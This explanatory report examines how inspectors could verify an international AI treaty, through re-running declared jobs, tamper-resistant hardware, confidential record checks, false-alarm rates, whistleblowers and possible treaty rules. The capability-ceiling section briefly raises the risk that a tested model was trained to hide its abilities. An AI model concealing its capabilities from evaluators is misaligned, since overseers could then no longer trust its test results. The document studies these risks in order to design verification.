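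Inspectors could check a limit on training without seeing the operator's code, and power readings also reveal relatively little about the operator's work. Both methods could help enforce such a limit, but they would do little to verify a promise about how AI is used, because both spying and medical work can be done with models that are already trained.

### Re-running samples of declared work

An inspector can check whether a company has described a job truthfully by running it again. The company keeps a record of the model, the request, the answer and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's seemingly random choices. It also gives the inspector a hash, a short code calculated from the record. If someone later changes the record, the hash will no longer match. The inspector picks some jobs at random, runs them again on computers both sides trust and compares the results. If one record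 in 1,000 is false, checking 3,000 random jobs gives about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false record.

Rounding complicates the comparison because chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different result. A cheat could blame a mismatch on this. The method in *DiFR* (2025) scores each word or word fragment in an answer against a trusted copy of the model and tests whether harmless rounding could explain the difference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting language models' exact output on four types of Nvidia chip (the L40, L40S, A100 and H100). If the operator reports the conditions of each run, as this method requires, including how many requests the chip handled together, a cheat can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

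Re-running declared jobs can't reveal undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, so far only a schematic design, that would hash and time-stamp all data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner would then have to show that the declared jobs account for all this traffic.

Inspectors could also check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing time. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors' measurements have a 5 percent margin of error, 360,000 chip-hours, as much as 500 chips provide in a month, could go to secret work without anyone noticing. This margin might be acceptable in a treaty on large training runs, but it would be far too large in one on hacking.

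Re-running jobs could expose a company's most valuable secrets, including its model weights and its customers' requests. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a shared computing centre, where the inspectors control the machines and the company controls what information leaves the building. They list both building such centres and detecting data designed to fool a partial re-run as unsolved problems. Storing the records would be much easier and would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model.

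Even a perfect re-run would show only that the record was accurate. The officer looking for flaws in a foreign grid could pass the test by truthfully declaring the model, request and answer. The gateway proposal explicitly excludes the question of whether declared work is permitted.

### Guarantees built into hardware

Some engineers want AI hardware to produce evidence of how it is used. In one proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could check what the chip runs, sign a record that nobody else could forge, and block work that breaks an agreed rule.

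Rival governments would each worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could supply one of two processors and the device would shut down if their outputs differed. They would also have inspectors take apart and examine a sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine one device in 1,000 and an attacker has compromised 1,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one is

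1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the attacker has compromised only 100 devices, the chance drops to about 10 percent. A secret training project would require many compromised devices, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one might be enough to steal a powerful model. They propose several other safeguards, including independent tests of every processor, so inspectors wouldn't depend on the sample alone.

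Secure hardware has a discouraging record so far. Baker and colleagues recount that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can't fix most flaws in a chip after making it, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. AI that is good at finding flaws may help designers test new hardware, but it could also help a government defeat that hardware.

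Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. They made that estimate in November 2024, when this work had little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research that year.

In principle, inspectors would learn only whether a chip had complied with the rules, which would expose much less than handing over records. But the processor would have to be able to apply those rules. It might be able to enforce a rule that only approved models may run, but it could not enforce a rule that users may look for flaws only to repair them, because it cannot detect what a user will do with the answer.

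### Examining records in confidence

To judge purpose, inspectors need to know what people ask models to do, but they may not need to read the requests themselves. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data, show another party only the result, and prove that it used the right program and data. For example, a government could prove that an agreed search of its records found no request to attack a foreign power station.

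After both sides approve the program, the owner runs it on the encrypted records inside hardware that hides the contents and signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues cite the pilot as evidence that the tools exist, but they expect current versions to be hackable. The pilot also involved willing partners, whereas a treaty would have to work between intelligence services that expected each other to cheat.

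Records can give clues to a user's purpose. If a user asks for an attack on a hospital's network and the model then connects to that hospital, the purpose is unlikely to be defensive unless the hospital agreed to a test. But a careful user can lie about who owns the target, or split the work into harmless-looking pieces and assemble the answers elsewhere. An AI inspector might notice patterns that a fixed program would miss, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues think this kind of inspection may become feasible but don't know when AI will be reliable enough.

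### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden. A check catches 95 percent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones. On average it raises 9.5 true alarms and 99.9 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%.

A government that treated every alarm as a violation would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Suppose it therefore acts only on jobs that also fail a second, independent check of equal quality. About 9 forbidden jobs and 1 permitted job fail both, and the share of true alarms rises to

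9.025 / (9.025 + 0.999) ≈ 90%.

This also misses slightly more violations, because each forbidden job has about a 90 percent chance of failing both checks, compared with a 95 percent chance of failing one. That matters little if a state breaks the rule repeatedly, since inspectors need to prove only one violation to show that it cheated.

Whether the checks are independent matters much more. A defensive search for flaws looks like preparation for an attack, so two programs reading the same request may make the same mistake. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only about 15 percent of the remaining alarms are true. The second check should therefore use different evidence. For example, after a program flags a request, inspectors could ask the owner of the targeted system whether it had agreed to the search. A foreign government might not answer, but a power company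 that had hired a testing firm would have little reason to refuse.

Real AI services handle far more than 10,000 jobs. With 10 forbidden jobs among 10 million, one check would produce about 100,000 false alarms and two independent checks about 1,000. A third would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but there would be only 8 or 9 true alarms, so about half of all alarms would still be false.

A false alarm needn't cause a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, and only later demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could ask the owner to switch off its chips during the investigation. Each step would help separate true alarms from false ones, but a country that faced 1,000 questions a month about innocent work might well stop answering them.

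### Whistleblowers and national intelligence

A chip can't record why an officer ordered a search for flaws, but the officer knows, and the programmer who carries it out may know too. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes that would give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, protection and perhaps rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Both methods are familiar, so governments could introduce them sooner than new hardware.

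These methods work best for large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. A cyber unit might need only five people to use a finished model, which would lower the chance to about 5 percent. Its members would probably also be carefully chosen and closely watched. As AI takes over more of the work, even large projects may employ fewer potential whistleblowers.

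Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, for example by recruiting an insider, intercepting messages or breaking into a network. But according to *How to Catch a GPU*, the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the data centre's internal network, where outside interception can't reach it, and operators can hide the few external signs by disconnecting the network.

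An agency that finds evidence of a forbidden purpose may be unable to show it to anyone without exposing its source, so other governments would have to decide whether to believe the accusation. In interviews, staff who explain why they did something may also reveal how they did it, though inspectors can limit this risk by agreeing on the questions in advance. Human sources are still the most direct evidence of purpose, but they are also the least predictable, so a treaty that relied mainly on them could not guarantee a particular chance of detection.

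### How certain and how soon

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from science. Seismologists could explain how often they might mistake an earthquake for an underground explosion, but political leaders had to decide how much doubt they could accept. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

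Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, draws three warnings from arms control. Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets, better monitoring tools can also be used for spying, and politicians can always demand more certainty. He thinks these problems make one another worse. A government afraid of spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI could speed up this cycle by extracting more secrets from the same data.

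History doesn't entirely support this pessimism, since satellites improved both spying and verification and the superpowers still agreed to limit their missiles. But satellites could count silos without revealing how the missiles inside worked, while AI records are harder to separate from valuable secrets. Daley proposes designing inspections that reveal only whether a country complied, and letting that country check what inspectors collected. He says researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works against a hostile state.

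*Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article by Panda and James McKeon (Panda, 2026), is less concerned with certainty. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, and Panda co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article criticising the nuclear analogy for AI. They warn that a government that doesn't know what its rival can do may prepare for the worst at great cost. On this view, an imperfect treaty should be compared with the uncertainty governments would face without one.

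The International Atomic Energy Agency's task is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, and inspectors aim to detect missing material within about a month if it is ready for weapons use. They need to notice a militarily important loss before anyone is likely to turn the material into a bomb, but they don't have to account for every gram.

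For AI training, the equivalent quantity would be the computing needed to build a dangerous model, which keeps shrinking. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a limit on computing would have to fall to one twenty-seventh of its original level after three years to cover the same ability. For a rule about use, the significant quantity might be a single job.

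Inspectors must detect a violation while others can still impose the penalty *c* in the inequality *p* × *c* > *g*. Daley argues that finding a forbidden training run after its owner has finished and copied the model is too late to count as a warning. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly calls for detection before a state gains a meaningful advantage. By contrast, a government that discovers a theft of trade secrets a year later can still impose sanctions. Detection could therefore be slower for rules about everyday espionage than for rules about a bid for superintelligence, as long as the evidence was eventually convincing.

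A cheat will also look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting a false record but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheat would build the hidden data centre, so *p*, the chance of detection, is about 30 percent however good the record checks are. Searching for hidden sites in several different ways would raise that chance. Three independent methods, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would together find a site 87.5 percent of the time.

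Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and describes this as a fragile political choice. A promise to reserve AI for deterrence would be especially fragile without checks, because keeping it would mean giving up large gains from everyday uses of AI.

### Three rules for a treaty

A treaty could limit how capable models may be, ban named applications, or restrict the purposes for which states use AI. The table compares what inspectors could check under each rule.

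| Rule | What inspectors could check now | What would need research | Ordinary uses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | Chips at declared sites, and models that developers hand over for testing | Tests both sides trust, and evidence that no stronger model exists | Many, unless the ceiling covers only a narrow skill |
| Ban on named applications | Violations with visible effects, such as a blackout, after they happen | Secret preparations, and software inside military systems | Few |
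| Purpose rule | Very little, apart from what insiders or spies reveal | Confidential checks on almost all use, including by small groups | Potentially many, if it allows only deterrence |

A ceiling on capability would suit dangerous skills that no model has yet. Inspectors could look for large training runs and test each model before its owner used it widely. But they would need to know that the model they tested was the one in use, and that nobody had trained it to hide its abilities. A ceiling on cyber skills would probably come too late, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos already exist. The owners could promise to delete these models, but Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that no copy survives.

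A ban on named applications is the most practical of the three for acts that others can observe, such as sabotaging a civilian power grid, because inspectors wouldn't have to enter a data centre. It would work badly for AI in nuclear launch decisions, because the evidence would be inside one of a state's most secret systems. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting frontier models specialised for military work by restricting their training data, such as data about weapons. They add that small models, which their methods might not detect, may often be good enough for narrow military tasks.

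A purpose rule comes closest to a deterrence-only role, but it is also the hardest to verify. If it allowed AI in cyber operations only as retaliation, inspectors would have to examine the work of intelligence agencies, which have the strongest reasons to refuse. Inspectors would also have to decide whether a search for security flaws was preparing for permitted retaliation or a forbidden first strike. No technical advance would settle this by itself, since the same preparation can serve both purposes.

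Governments could try to avoid the question of how a particular AI system is used by keeping it switched off. Barnett suggests that states could disconnect their chips as a last resort for halting AI development, and let rivals' inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. A state could do the same with a cluster reserved for retaliation. Inspectors could seal the building, monitor its electricity supply and confirm that nobody had used the chips, much as they might confirm that a missile was still in its silo.

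However, a model may still be in use when its cluster is idle, because the owner could run another copy of the weights on a few chips elsewhere. To rule this out, inspectors would have to find every small cluster able to run the model and check what it was being used for. They might instead hope that someone would report the second copy, but only a few people would need to know about it.
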